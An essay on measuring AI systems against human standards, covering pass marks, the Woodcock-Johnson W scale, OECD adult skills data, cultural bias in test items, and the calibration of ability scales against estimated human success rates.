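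A standard that names a kind of person has no such independent basis. Judge A's 0.60 for the calculus question is a prediction that six in ten barely well-educated adults would get it right, which anyone could check by testing some of them. A panel that sets a pass mark for "a well-educated adult" is therefore estimating a norm without collecting the data. Angoff's argument barely weakens the claim that a system can answer 90% of the questions in a domain, but it is a serious objection to calling 90% the level of a well-educated adult when nobody has tested any.

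Shepard recommends that judges consider both the questions and data on how people perform. The Dutch psychologist Willem Hofstee turned this into a procedure in which judges name the highest and lowest pass marks they would accept, and the highest and lowest failure rates. The final pass mark is a compromise between the two ranges, based on how people scored. A panel could use this procedure for AI by testing a sample of educated adults and naming the failure rates it would accept among them.

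### The W scale and the Relative Proficiency Index

The Woodcock-Johnson tests of cognitive ability and school achievement combine both kinds of information in one score. Their fifth edition follows CHC theory and has norms from 5,837 people aged 3 to over 90 (LaForte, Dailey and McGrew, 2025, *WJ V Technical Abstract*). The tests use the **W scale**, which measures a person's ability and a question's difficulty in the same units. A person with an ability of 510 has an even chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 510.

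For other questions, the chance depends on the difference between ability and difficulty. It is easiest to follow in odds, which are the number of successes for each failure, so a 90% success rate means odds of 9 to 1. Every ten W points multiply the odds by three. Individual Psychometrics' *Relative Proficiency*, a textbook chapter, gives the formula, in which A is the person's ability and D is the question's difficulty:

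Chance of success = 1 / (1 + 9^((D − A) / 20))

If the person is 10 points above the question, the exponent is −1/2 and the chance is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%. Richard Woodcock and Marshall Dahl introduced the scale in 1971. It is a linear rescaling of the natural logarithm of the odds, the usual unit in item response theory. One of those units equals 20 / ln 9 (about 9.10) W points, and zero becomes 500. This conversion factor makes the chances round numbers at differences of 10 and 20 points.

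The **Relative Proficiency Index** (RPI) uses this scale to compare a person with a reference group. It predicts how often the person would succeed at tasks that the average member of the group gets right 90% of the time. An RPI of 75/90 means 75% success on those tasks.

| Person's W score compared with the group's average | Odds of success | Success where the group's average member succeeds 90% of the time |
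|---|---|---|
| 20 points higher | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| 10 points higher | 27 to 1 | 96.4% |
| Equal | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 10 points lower | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 20 points lower | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 40 points lower | 1 to 9 | 10% |

The publisher's guide to the fourth edition, Riverside Insights' *Woodcock-Johnson IV Standard Score and Relative Proficiency Index (RPI) Interpretation Charts*, gives similar figures. A person 7 to 13 points below the average has an RPI between 67/90 and 82/90 and would find the group's typical tasks "difficult". For a person 14 to 30 points below, the range is 24/90 to 67/90 and the tasks are "very difficult". The formula gives values within two percentage points of these limits.

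The index can show differences that a percentile does not. Suppose the standard deviation of W scores is 10 points for one ability and 20 for another. A person one standard deviation below average in both is at the 16th percentile in each, but has an RPI of 75/90 in the first and 50/90 in the second. This person would struggle much more with ordinary tasks that use the second ability, because people vary more in it.

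The RPI still depends on who is in the norm sample, because that sample sets the average. Suppose all adults average 500 and graduates average 510. A system with a W score of 520 would have an RPI of about 99/90 against all adults and 96/90 against graduates, though its W score would be the same. Percentiles and standard scores change in the same way. In *Comparing Age- and Grade-Based Norms on the Woodcock-Johnson III Normative Update*, Harrison (2019) scored identical raw results using norms for people aged 18 to 29 and for students in their college years. The standard scores were significantly lower under the college norms.

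For very strong performers, nearly every RPI is close to 100/90. An evaluator can instead ask how often the average person would succeed at tasks that the strong performer gets right 90% of the time. If the gap between them is 50 points, the average person would succeed about 3.6% of the time.

An evaluator could apply the idea to AI without using Woodcock-Johnson questions. They could estimate the difficulty of new tasks from human results, then place a system on the same scale, much as Romero and colleagues do with levels of demand. But the formula assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for everyone. If a system solves tasks that are hard for people and fails easy ones, a single W score will predict its performance badly.

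### What each kind of score supports

A mastery score helps predict how well a system will do a task. A firm that wants software to file expense claims can decide whether errors in 3% of them are acceptable. Knowing that the software is at the 90th percentile of adults wouldn't help much, because most adults might be bad at filing claims. The firm also doesn't have to update its requirement when people get better or worse at the task.

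A percentile supports claims about how unusual a performance is and whether the available people could do better. The firm would need human results to judge whether the software makes fewer mistakes than its staff, and an evaluator would need them to call an ability "human-level".

Human results also help in comparing different abilities. Shepard notes that if 10% of students fail a reading test and 35% fail a mathematics test, the school may teach reading better or the reading test may have a more lenient pass mark. The same uncertainty affects the AGI Score. GPT-5 got 10 points in mathematics and 4 in visual processing, but this doesn't show that it did better relative to people in mathematics, because people may also find the visual pass marks harder to meet. An evaluator could compare the two abilities directly using human percentiles on both sets of tests.

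Reporting how much of a domain a system can do tracks progress over time better than reporting whether it passed. A pass rate changes only when test-takers cross the cut score, so it misses improvement that stays above or below it. Burden goes further and recommends describing the limits of a system's ability. For example, an 80% success rate on a set of mazes depends on how many hard mazes the set contains. The largest maze the system can reliably solve is more informative, and it shouldn't change if someone adds easy mazes.

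### Questions similar to those a model has seen

A mastery claim infers from answers to the test questions how well the test-taker knows the rest of the domain. This inference is fairly safe for a person who hasn't seen the questions before, because people can't remember thousands of past papers and usually have to learn the subject to do well. An AI model may have trained on more practice questions than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the same score is weaker evidence that it has learned the subject.

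Suppose 24 of the 40 questions on the algebra test closely resemble questions from a model's training, and the model gets all of them right. If it also solves half of the other 16, it scores 32 and reaches the cut score. The evaluator would conclude that it can do 80% of school algebra, although it can do only 50% of the unfamiliar questions. An evaluator could leave out the familiar questions, but outsiders rarely know which ones they are, and a question can be familiar without being identical to one in the training data.

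Even questions whose exact wording is new may allow a shortcut. In both fraction questions above, the larger fraction has the larger numerator. A model that had learned to pick the larger numerator would answer both correctly without comparing the fractions, but would fail on 5/7 and 8/13. *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures* (Linn, 1980) argues that a clearly defined domain and a careful way of generating questions are not enough to justify conclusions from a score. Evaluators also need evidence about how test-takers reach their answers and how well the results predict performance elsewhere.

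Percentiles have the same problem. Meadows and colleagues explain that a test-taker who reached the 90th percentile after preparing for the exact questions would probably have scored lower without that preparation. The comparison is unfair because the people in the norm sample had no such help. Publishers of norm-referenced tests keep their questions secret for this reason.

A pass mark can mislead even when nothing on the test is familiar to the model, because judges set it with human patterns of success in mind. On the five-question test, a person who can find a derivative can almost certainly work out a discount. A model might find the derivative, get the discount wrong, and still pass with 4 out of 5. Burden raises a similar question about a chess program that could beat a world champion but lose to an amateur. Its average result would be a poor guide to its next game. An evaluator can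 guard against such uneven performance by requiring success on the basic questions as well as a minimum total.

Evaluators usually check for familiarity by writing new questions or changing the old ones. However, Graziotin, Lenberg and colleagues (2020) warn in *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* that modifying the questions in an established psychological test destroys the evidence that it is reliable and valid. A reworded question may be easier or harder for people, so the old cut score may no longer fit. The evaluator should therefore give both versions to people who haven't seen either. If these people average 75% on both and a model drops from 95% on the old questions to 70% on the new ones, familiarity is the most likely explanation, and 70% is the better estimate of what the model can do.

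## Differences of schooling, language and culture

An evaluator who tests well-educated adults, instead of guessing how they would perform, has to recruit them by something known before the test, which in practice means their qualifications. But people with the same qualification perform differently depending on where they studied, so a qualification is not a good substitute for a level of ability.

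### What a degree says about reading and mathematics

The best evidence comes from the Survey of Adult Skills, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs about once a decade. For the latest round, in 2022 and 2023, adults in 31 countries and economies took tests of literacy, numeracy and problem solving. As with the W scale, tasks and people have positions on the same scale, which here runs from 0 to 500. According to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, people aged 16 to 65 averaged 260 points in literacy, with a standard deviation of 55, and 263 in numeracy, with a standard deviation of 58. (The two scales use different units, so these averages don't mean that people are better with numbers than with texts.)

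Education makes a large difference within countries. The OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults* covers people aged 25 to 64. Those with a tertiary education, which includes shorter courses as well as university degrees, averaged 283 in literacy, while those who hadn't finished upper secondary school averaged 207. Among the tertiary-educated, 60% reached Level 3, which requires interpreting and evaluating information in long or dense texts. But 13% were at Level 1 or below, so at best they could find one clearly stated piece of information in a short text.

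Adults with less schooling in one country can have higher average skills than adults with more schooling in another. Finns who had stopped after upper secondary school averaged 288 in literacy, compared with 249 for Chilean graduates. The table gives rough percentiles among all adults in the survey's OECD countries, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Group | Average literacy score | Approximate percentile |
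|---|---|---|
| Graduates in Chile | 249 | 42nd |
| Graduates, OECD average | 283 | 66th |
| Upper secondary education only, Finland | 288 | 69th |
| Graduates in Finland | 314 | 84th |

Finland and Chile are extreme cases, but graduates in many countries score below less-educated adults elsewhere. The OECD reports that Finns with only an upper secondary education outperformed the graduates of 19 of the 31 participants, and that Chilean graduates scored below the upper secondary average of 17 other countries. An AI system that scored 285 would do slightly better than the average graduate in the OECD and slightly worse than the average Finn who never went to university.

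These differences affect any norm sample chosen by schooling, including the one in Google DeepMind's framework, which requires at least an upper secondary education but doesn't specify a country. In Finland, such a sample would average between 288 and 314 in literacy. In Chile, it would average less than 249, because it would also include people with less schooling than graduates. The gap is at least 39 points, or 0.7 of a standard deviation. If scores vary about as much in the Chilean sample as in the whole survey, a system that matched the Finnish sample's average would outscore at least three-quarters of the Chilean sample.

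Graduates' scores also vary with the subject of their degree. Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics averaged 304 in numeracy and other graduates averaged 285, a gap that ranged from 5 points in Croatia to 28 in Japan. In literacy, the gap was only 6 points. A study that recruits its volunteers from a computer science department will therefore probably set a higher human standard in mathematics than in reading, even though the same "well-educated" volunteers set both.

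A degree doesn't represent the same level of skill at different times either. The OECD reports that graduates' average literacy score fell by 9 points between the two rounds of the survey, but advises some caution because it changed parts of the survey. More people have degrees than a decade ago, but the OECD's *How adults' proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* concludes that rising educational attainment did not make up for adults' loss of skills. An evaluator who used first-round graduates as the reference group would have set a slightly higher bar than one who used second-round graduates.

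### How much schooling raises test scores

The gap between graduates and other people is only partly an effect of education. In Finland, graduates scored 89 points higher in literacy than people who hadn't finished upper secondary school. When the OECD compared people of similar age, gender, immigrant background, home language and parental education, the gap fell to 51 points. In Estonia, the same adjustment only reduced the gap from 61 points to 59. Even the adjusted gaps partly reflect selection, because children who do well on tests tend to stay in education longer.

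In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) tried to isolate the effect of schooling on intelligence. They combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people, and used only studies with some protection against selection bias.

| Type of study | Whom it compares | Gain per extra year of school, in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier score as a control | People who had similar scores when young but spent different lengths of time in education | 1.2 |
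| Change in the law | People who had to stay at school longer because of a reform and people who didn't | 2.1 |
| Cut-off date for starting school | Children of nearly the same age in adjacent school years | 5.2 |

One study used a Norwegian reform of the 1960s that added two years of compulsory schooling. Municipalities introduced it at different times, so men of the same age had different amounts of schooling when they took the army's intelligence test. The researchers estimated a gain of about 3.7 points per extra year of schooling.

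The average across all three types of study was 3.4 points, but I would not use this figure for adults. The studies of cut-off dates tested children of about ten, often on material that schools teach directly, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of whether those gains lasted into adulthood. The other two types followed people for much longer and suggest 1 to 2 points per year. Legal changes mostly affect pupils who would otherwise have left school as early as possible, so they provide little evidence about university.

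Nobody knows whether the gains from successive years of schooling add up. If they did, four years of university would raise IQ by about 5 to 8 points, or between a third and just over half of a standard deviation. The average literacy gap between graduates and people with an upper secondary education is 33 points, or 0.6 of a standard deviation. The two figures come from different tests, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but they are consistent with schooling producing much of the gap and selection some of it.

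An evaluator can't avoid the effects of schooling by leaving out school subjects. In the studies of legal changes, an extra year of school raised scores on tests of reasoning, memory and speed by about 2.3 points, at least as much as it raised scores on vocabulary and general knowledge. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't determine whether education improves a general ability or a collection of specific skills. In either case, the average human score on a reasoning test depends partly on how long the people in the norm sample went to school.

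### Samples from unusual societies

Psychologists have often studied people because they were nearby. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) cites an analysis of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. It found that 96% of the people studied came from Western industrialised countries, which had 12% of the world's population. The United States alone accounted for 68%. In the leading journal of social psychology, two-thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of students on psychology courses. Henrich and colleagues use the term WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

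A narrow sample can still support a general conclusion if people everywhere are alike in the relevant respect, or if the sample is near the middle of the human range. Henrich and colleagues reviewed studies comparing societies and found that neither condition was safe to assume. WEIRD people were often outliers, including in values such as fairness. Societies also differed in how strongly people experienced optical illusions about the length of lines, which many psychologists would have expected to work the same way in everyone. Henrich and colleagues expect that people share a great deal of their psychology, but object that the existing samples can't show which parts.

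The review mostly left out traits that researchers already expect to vary between individuals, so it is weak evidence about how norms for ability tests would differ between countries. It applies more directly to papers that call the average of a few students "human performance". If an AI system is supposed to match a well-educated adult, a sample of educated people is appropriate, but they don't have to be Western or rich.

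In their reply, *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, Baumard and Sperber (2010) agreed that the imbalance in samples does harm but questioned some of the differences between societies. Their example was economic games, in which players decide how to divide money. People in different places may play differently because they interpret the situation differently, not because of any deep difference in psychology. Similarly, if one group misunderstands a question on an ability test, its low score on that question is poor evidence of its ability.

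### When equally able people differ on a question

Test developers find such questions by checking for **differential item functioning** (DIF), which occurs when people from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly although they are equally good at what the test measures. The comparison has to be between people of equal ability, as the textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* emphasises, because groups can also differ on a question when one of them knows more. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call the raw difference in results "impact" to distinguish it from DIF.

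Suppose American and Indian graduates take a 40-question general knowledge test. One question asks which amendment to the US Constitution gave women the vote. The evaluator sorts the graduates into bands by their scores on the other 39 questions and compares people within each band.

| Score on the other questions | Americans who answer correctly | Indians who answer correctly | Ratio of the odds |
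|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 19 | 40% | 10% | 6 |
| 20 to 29 | 60% | 20% | 6 |
| 30 to 39 | 80% | 40% | 6 |

In the lowest band, the Americans' odds of success are 40 to 60 and the Indians' are 10 to 90, so the Americans' odds are six times as high. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which Holland and Thayer (1986) proposed for this purpose in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, combines the ratios from all the bands into one. A result of 1 would mean that the question works the same way for both groups. Here the result is 6, so the question depends heavily on something other than general knowledge, presumably on having gone to school in America.

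Suppose another question is about percentages, and that in both groups 30% of people in the bottom band, 60% in the middle band and 90% in the top band answer it correctly. If half of the Indians are in the top band and a quarter in each of the others, while half of the Americans are in the bottom band and a quarter in each of the others, then 68% of the Indians and 53% of the Americans will get it right. This large difference is all impact, because Indians and Americans with the same score on the rest of the test do equally well on the question.

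The method works only if the score used for matching is fair. *A DIF Primer* (2003), from the testing organisation ETS, describes a precaution in which the analysis is run once, the suspicious questions are removed from the matching score, and the analysis is run again. This helps when a few questions are unfair. If 30 of the 40 questions were about the United States, an Indian with the same total as an American would usually know more about everything else, and the analysis might flag the few questions about India as unfair. DIF analysis can find questions that don't fit the rest of a test, but it can't show that the whole test favours one country.

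It also can't show whether a difference is a fault. On a test of American history, the question about the amendment would be good, and Americans would do better because they know more American history. The question becomes a problem when the evaluator reports the result as general knowledge.

### English and American content in the AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their examples are specific to English and "not culturally agnostic", and they suggest that other researchers adapt them. How much this limitation matters depends on the ability and how it is scored.

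English usage, one of the four abilities that make up reading and writing, is the clearest case. It covers capitalisation, punctuation, spelling and correct usage. A Brazilian lawyer who writes superb Portuguese but poor English would lose points on it. This isn't differential item functioning (DIF), because the test measures what its name suggests, but the total score then describes an educated adult who writes English well.

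The example task in American history is to analyse the goals of the civil rights movement in the 1950s, which would be hard for many educated people outside the United States. This matters less because a system needs only two of the four history subjects and could choose European and world history. The remaining examples still lean towards the West, with the Congress of Vienna in European history and Greek and Roman sculpture in art history. The choice of subjects also helps a system more than a person, since a system that has read about all four can use whichever two it knows best.

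Culture is worth 2 points, split between current affairs and popular culture. The example for current affairs is to name the president of the United States, which people in many countries could do. The example for popular culture is to identify someone from a picture. Fame varies with country and age, and a film star well known to Indian graduates may be unknown to most graduates in Germany. Hendrycks and colleagues define general knowledge as what is familiar to most well-educated people, or important enough that most of them have come across it. An evaluator could test whether the questions fit that definition by giving them to graduates in several countries and checking for differential item functioning (DIF).

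English also matters in domains meant to test something other than language. One task in long-term memory retrieval is to list English words that are palindromes, and one in auditory processing is to judge whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. A Korean adult with an excellent memory and good hearing could do badly on both. Other tasks would work almost anywhere, such as solving a maze or predicting what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete.

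These choices probably favor current AI systems over most of the world's educated adults. Developers train language models on a great deal of English text, much of it American, so a model has an advantage similar to that of the American graduates in the table above. GPT-5's full marks for reading and writing are evidence of its ability in English, but they don't show how well it writes Bengali or whether it knows what an educated Indonesian would know. "A well-educated English-speaking adult" would be a more accurate name for this part of the standard.

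### Testing the same system in several languages

Translating the questions changes the test. A list of English palindromes has no translation, so the evaluator would have to write a new task and find out how hard it is. Finnish words are written almost exactly as they sound, which makes spelling much easier in Finnish than in English, so a 90% mark in one language doesn't represent the same ability as a 90% mark in the other. Even with an accurate translation, evaluators would have to test people in both countries to find out whether the two versions were equally difficult.

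The language of a test also affects people's scores. According to the OECD, immigrant graduates who don't speak the host country's language at home scored an average of 41 points lower in literacy than native-born graduates with native-born parents. Some of that gap may reflect the quality of their earlier schooling, but some must come from taking a reading test in a second language. A fair comparison between people and an AI system would let the people use the language they know best.

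An AI system has no first language in this sense, and its skill in a language can differ from its knowledge of a region where that language is spoken. An evaluator can measure the two separately by varying both the language of the questions and the region they cover. The results below are invented.

| Questions | Asked in English | Asked in Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and science | 90% | 84% |
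| History and daily life of Bangladesh | 70% | 68% |

This system scores 6 percentage points lower in Bengali than in English on arithmetic and science, and 2 points lower on questions about Bangladesh. Its scores on the Bangladesh questions are lower than its arithmetic and science scores by 20 points in English and 16 in Bengali. If the two sets of questions are equally hard, the system's main weakness is its knowledge of the country, and better Bengali would hardly help. To check whether the sets are equally hard, the evaluator would give both to educated Bangladeshis. If these adults averaged 75% on each set, the system would be above them in arithmetic and science and below them in local knowledge.

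The claim determines which of the four results should count. A system can match some well-educated adult by doing well in its best language alone. If the claim is that it matches well-educated adults wherever they live, its results in its weakest language and on the least familiar region matter most, and an average over languages would hide them.

### Making the whole world the reference group

Romero and colleagues try to avoid choosing a country or a level of schooling by comparing AI with everyone alive. They start with ADeLe, which rates how demanding a question is in 18 respects, each on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. These include logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, knowledge of the natural sciences, and "volume", which depends on how long a competent person would need to read and complete the task. A language model assigns the ratings from written descriptions of the levels, without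 seeing how anyone performed on the question.

The ratings are criterion-referenced, and nothing guarantees that level 3 in reasoning is as rare among people as level 3 in knowledge. Romero and colleagues therefore link the levels to the share of the world's population that would answer correctly:

L = −log_B(p)

Here L is the level, p is the share of people who succeed, and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, one that 1% can answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1% can answer is at level 3. Every further level divides the number of successful people by B. (For part of the analysis, the researchers use a variant that adds half a level to every result, which doesn't affect the base.)

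Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues ask language models to estimate p. One prompt contains a question from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in which students calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. In the prompt, the researchers describe the students who took the test, report that 19% of them got the question right, and ask what percentage of the whole world would succeed, taking into account age, access to education, forgetting, health and other differences. If the model answered 5%, the question would be at level 1.3 on a scale with a base of 10.

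"The whole world" is a less demanding group than it may sound, because it includes babies, who can't answer any of the questions, and people whose abilities have declined with age. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that AI may reach this group's level more easily than that of healthy, educated people. But they say the choice matters little once the scale is fixed, because an evaluator can then measure graduates or any other group on it. This is a good answer as long as the estimates of p are accurate.

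### How accurate the estimates are

The researchers checked the method on cases where they knew the right answer. They gave five language models the results of a subgroup, such as the women or the participants from one country, and asked for the success rate of everyone who had taken the test. They also calculated how well the subgroup's unadjusted results matched those of the whole sample.

The questions in the table come from ICAR, a free collection of short reasoning tests, and TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. The error is the average distance between the estimate and the true success rate, in percentage points. The correlation is 1 if the estimates rise and fall exactly in line with the true rates, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

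| | Error, ICAR | Correlation, ICAR | Error, TIMSS | Correlation, TIMSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five language models | 3.0 to 4.3 | 0.92 to 0.98 | 12.1 to 16.4 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| Subgroup's results, unadjusted | 6.8 | 0.95 | 12.9 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, all five models' estimates had smaller errors than the unadjusted results, and three models' estimates also correlated more closely with the true values. On TIMSS, every model's estimates correlated less closely with the true values than the unadjusted results did. An evaluator who wanted to know which TIMSS questions are hardest would do better to use one country's results unadjusted than to have any of these models adjust them. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-5 Chat did have slightly smaller average errors on TIMSS than the unadjusted results. They may have corrected for a country being generally strong or weak while ranking the questions less accurately.

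The comparison isn't perfectly fair to the models, because 0.83 is an average over 87 separate country samples, whereas each model's correlation pools its estimates for all the countries. Pooling can lower a correlation when countries differ in their overall level. But Romero and colleagues also analysed the estimates country by country and found two groups, with correlations of about 0.59 and 0.02, both well below 0.83.

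Romero and colleagues attribute the weak results to varied TIMSS questions and differences between countries, and they expect better models to solve the problem. That may happen, but the same two factors also affect the unadjusted results, which were much better. They conclude that the method preserves the ranking of human success rates, which is true for ICAR but not for TIMSS.

The two groups of countries also give some evidence of how well language models know different parts of the world. The group with the higher correlation includes the United States, England, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. The group with a correlation near zero includes Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, but also Singapore, Korea and Finland. For these countries, a model's estimates gave almost no information about which questions were hard. Romero and colleagues conclude that the method becomes predictably less reliable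 as cultural distance from the English-speaking world grows.

I find "predictable" too strong. The researchers sorted the countries by how well the models had done, so one group was bound to look better, and they explained the split afterwards. Finland is culturally closer to England than Egypt is, and they have to explain Finland's place by its curriculum instead. Still, a striking number of English-speaking countries ended up together. Most people live outside those countries, so the method seems least reliable for most of the population it is meant to describe.

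Extrapolating to the whole world is also much harder than the task in these checks, because each subgroup was part of the sample whose results the models had to estimate. In ICAR's original sample of nearly 97,000 people, about three-quarters lived in the United States and most were students. Even if a model can estimate the whole sample's results from those of the women in it, it may not be able to estimate the results of farmers in Ethiopia.

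No one knows the true figures for the world, but the models disagree so much that some of their estimates must be far off. On the TIMSS questions, DeepSeek's estimates for the world differed from the pupils' actual results by 9 percentage points on average, and those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45 points. DeepSeek's estimates must therefore have differed from each of the others' by at least 34 points on average. Suppose that 60% of pupils answered a question correctly, and that one model estimated 51% for the world and another 17%. With a base of 10, the first estimate would put the question at level 0.3 and the second at level 0.8.

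### Levels that mean different things

The estimates of p also determine the bases. For each kind of demand, Romero and colleagues selected the questions where that demand was the highest or tied for highest. They averaged the estimated difficulty of the questions at each ADeLe level and drew a straight line through the averages. A steep line means success becomes much rarer from one level to the next. If the slope is m when difficulty is measured in powers of ten, the base is 10^m. For example, the slope for volume was 1.50, so its base is about 32.

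| Demand | Fitted base | How many times fewer people succeed two levels higher |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 300 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 45 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1.6 |

ADeLe originally used a base of 10 for every scale as a rule of thumb, which meant that 100 times fewer people reached a level two steps higher. If the fitted bases are right, a system that moves up two levels in knowledge overtakes a far larger share of the people who had matched it than a system that moves up two levels in comprehension. Comparing the raw levels would hide this difference. After making the scales comparable, Romero and colleagues found that current AI systems rank higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

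They describe the knowledge scale as well calibrated and see no reason to change its base. But over three levels, success becomes 1,000 times rarer with a base of 10 and about 130 times rarer with a base of 5.1. Keeping the original base of 10 would therefore make a system's knowledge look almost eight times as exceptional as it is.

The bases near 1 are harder to interpret. A base of exactly 1 would mean that people find every level equally hard, and the formula for L would require dividing by zero. Romero and colleagues suggest that the upper levels for comprehension and spatial reasoning are easier than their descriptions imply and should move down. The language model may also have assigned the levels badly, or the estimates of p may have been too noisy to reveal a real difference. For social cognition, the fitted line sloped the wrong way, as if harder questions were easier for people,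 which the researchers attribute to having few questions at the higher levels. Each line is fitted to at most five averages, so a few poor estimates could change a base considerably.

Evaluators could test the method on better data before anyone relies on its bases. The Survey of Adult Skills has results from adults of all levels of schooling in 31 countries. An evaluator could give a language model the Finnish results for each task, ask it to estimate the Chilean ones, and compare the estimates with how Chileans actually performed. This would test whether the model can extrapolate from one population to another, rather than from part of a sample to the whole. If the estimates were no closer to the actual Chilean results than the unadjusted Finnish results were, the evaluator would have good reason to distrust the same model's estimates for countries where nobody has taken the test.

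## Checking whether well-educated adults would earn full marks

If 100% is set at the level of a well-educated adult, a sample of well-educated adults should score close to 100%. Giving them the test would check this, but Hendrycks and colleagues report no human results for the AGI Score battery as a whole, and no other group seems to have published any.

A trial would last at least a week, because some memory tasks come 48 hours after the learning and others a week after. The evaluator would also have to adapt a few tasks for people. Three points are for generating pictures and videos, such as a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people often need tools to express a complicated image, and they treat these tasks as a proxy for imagination rather than a direct equivalent of a human skill. The evaluator could give people software or leave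 out those three points.

The sample wouldn't have to be very large. If none of 200 randomly chosen graduates earned full marks, the evaluator could be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of graduates would. Without such a trial, the evaluator could still make a rough estimate from the scoring rules and studies of similar tests.

### What the scoring rules imply

For each of the ten speed tasks, a system earns a point by doing at least as well as the average well-educated adult. About half of well-educated adults are slower than that, so they would average only about 5 of the 10 points. If a few very slow people pull the average down, somewhat more than half would pass. Five of the fluency points have the same kind of rule, and well-educated adults would average about 2.5 of those.

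Graduates would also lose points on Raven's matrices, where full marks require a score at the 90th percentile. Suppose again that they score half a standard deviation above the general population. In each of the two formats, about 22% would get both points and 47% would get one. They would average about 1.8 out of 4 in total over the two formats.

Even if every graduate earned all the other 81 points, the group's average AGI Score would be only about 90%. Someone exactly average at everything would get full marks for speed, but real people are faster than average at some tasks and slower at others.

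### Meeting the bar in all ten domains

To earn 100%, a person has to meet the bar in every domain. If each bar is the median of the person's own group, the chance of meeting all ten is 1 in 1,024 when the domains are unrelated and 1 in 11 when every pair has a correlation of 0.5. These are the same chances as for Google DeepMind's ten faculties.

Take eleven random numbers from the same bell curve, centred on zero. Ten of them belong to the ten domains and the eleventh is shared. The person's score in each domain is:

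Score = (the domain's own number − the shared number) / √2

Dividing by √2 keeps the standard deviation at 1. Half of the variation in each score comes from the shared number, so every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5. A score is above the median when the domain's own number is larger than the shared one, so all ten scores are above the median only when the shared number is the lowest of the eleven numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance that all ten scores are above the median is 1 in 11.

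About 4% of people would reach all ten medians if the assumed correlation were 0.3, and about 17% would if it were 0.7. The required score affects this share even more than the correlation does, as the table shows.

| Share of people who meet the bar in each domain | Share who meet all ten, domains unrelated | Share who meet all ten, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.2% |
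| 50% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 80% | 11% | 38% |
| 90% | 35% | 60% |

Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between domain scores, about 86% of the group would have to meet the bar in each domain for half of the group to meet it in all ten. A bar that an ordinary member of the group would meet in every domain therefore has to be quite low in each.

### Low scores in healthy adults

Neuropsychologists have studied this problem because they need to know whether a patient's low score indicates illness. Tanner-Eggen, Balzer and colleagues (2015), in *The Neuropsychological Assessment of Cognitive Deficits Considering Measures of Performance Variability*, analysed the results of 530 healthy Swiss adults on 13 tests of memory, attention, planning and spatial ability, which produced 20 scores per person. A common clinical cut-off for a low score is the 16th percentile. With that cut-off, 73% of the sample had at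 least one low score and 41% had three or more. Even with a cut-off at the 2nd percentile, 17% had at least one.

These results were unsurprising. Tanner-Eggen and colleagues cite a 2009 review by Binder, Iverson and Brooks, who found that low scores were common in the norm samples of several test batteries and recommended that test developers publish how common such scores are.

The Swiss results also give a rough check on the assumed correlation. If the 20 scores were unrelated, about 97% of people would have at least one low result. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.4, 72% would, which is almost exactly the observed share. At that correlation, about 6% of people would reach the median in all ten domains, rather than 9%. This is only a guide, since a domain score that combines several tests usually correlates more strongly with other domains than a single test does.

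Education reduces the number of low scores but doesn't eliminate them. Among the Swiss adults with at least 12 years of schooling and training, 38% had three or more low results, compared with 73% of those with less. These figures are approximate, since they don't quite average to the figure for the whole sample. *Improving the Methodology for Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment in Intellectually High-Functioning Adults* reports results for tests of abilities such as memory, attention and speed from the NIH Toolbox, a shorter American battery. Of the adults with at least 16 years of education, 36% had at least one score on these tests at or below the 16th percentile for their age. Among people with very high vocabulary and reading scores, 19% did. *Intraindividual neuropsychological test variability* (2013) concludes that "abnormal" scores are common enough among intelligent, educated people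 to cause false diagnoses.

A person who scores low on one of these tests would lose points on the AGI Score wherever the pass mark is average performance or better, as it is for speed, most of fluency and Raven's matrices. They would not always lose points elsewhere. Someone at the 10th percentile for recognising pictures, for example, can still identify a golden retriever.

### Remembering a word list for two days

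The task of recalling 10 to 20 words after 48 hours requires at least 90% precision and 90% recall. For a list of 20 words, a person must name at least 18 of them. Someone who names exactly 18 can add at most two wrong words.

There don't seem to be published norms for this delay, since standard memory tests usually ask for the words again within the same session. People find even that hard. *Neuropsychological Assessment of Community-Dwelling Older Adults in Almaty, Kazakhstan* includes a test of recalling ten words a short time after learning them over three trials. Those with more than 12 years of schooling recalled a median of 5 words, and a quarter recalled 3 or fewer. Younger adults would do better, but they would need to do much better to recall nine words after two days.

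The same older adults did far better when they only had to recognise the words. Their median score was 9 out of 10, and they usually rejected all ten words that had not been on the list. An evaluator who tested recognition instead of recall would find that people scored much closer to the 90% standard.

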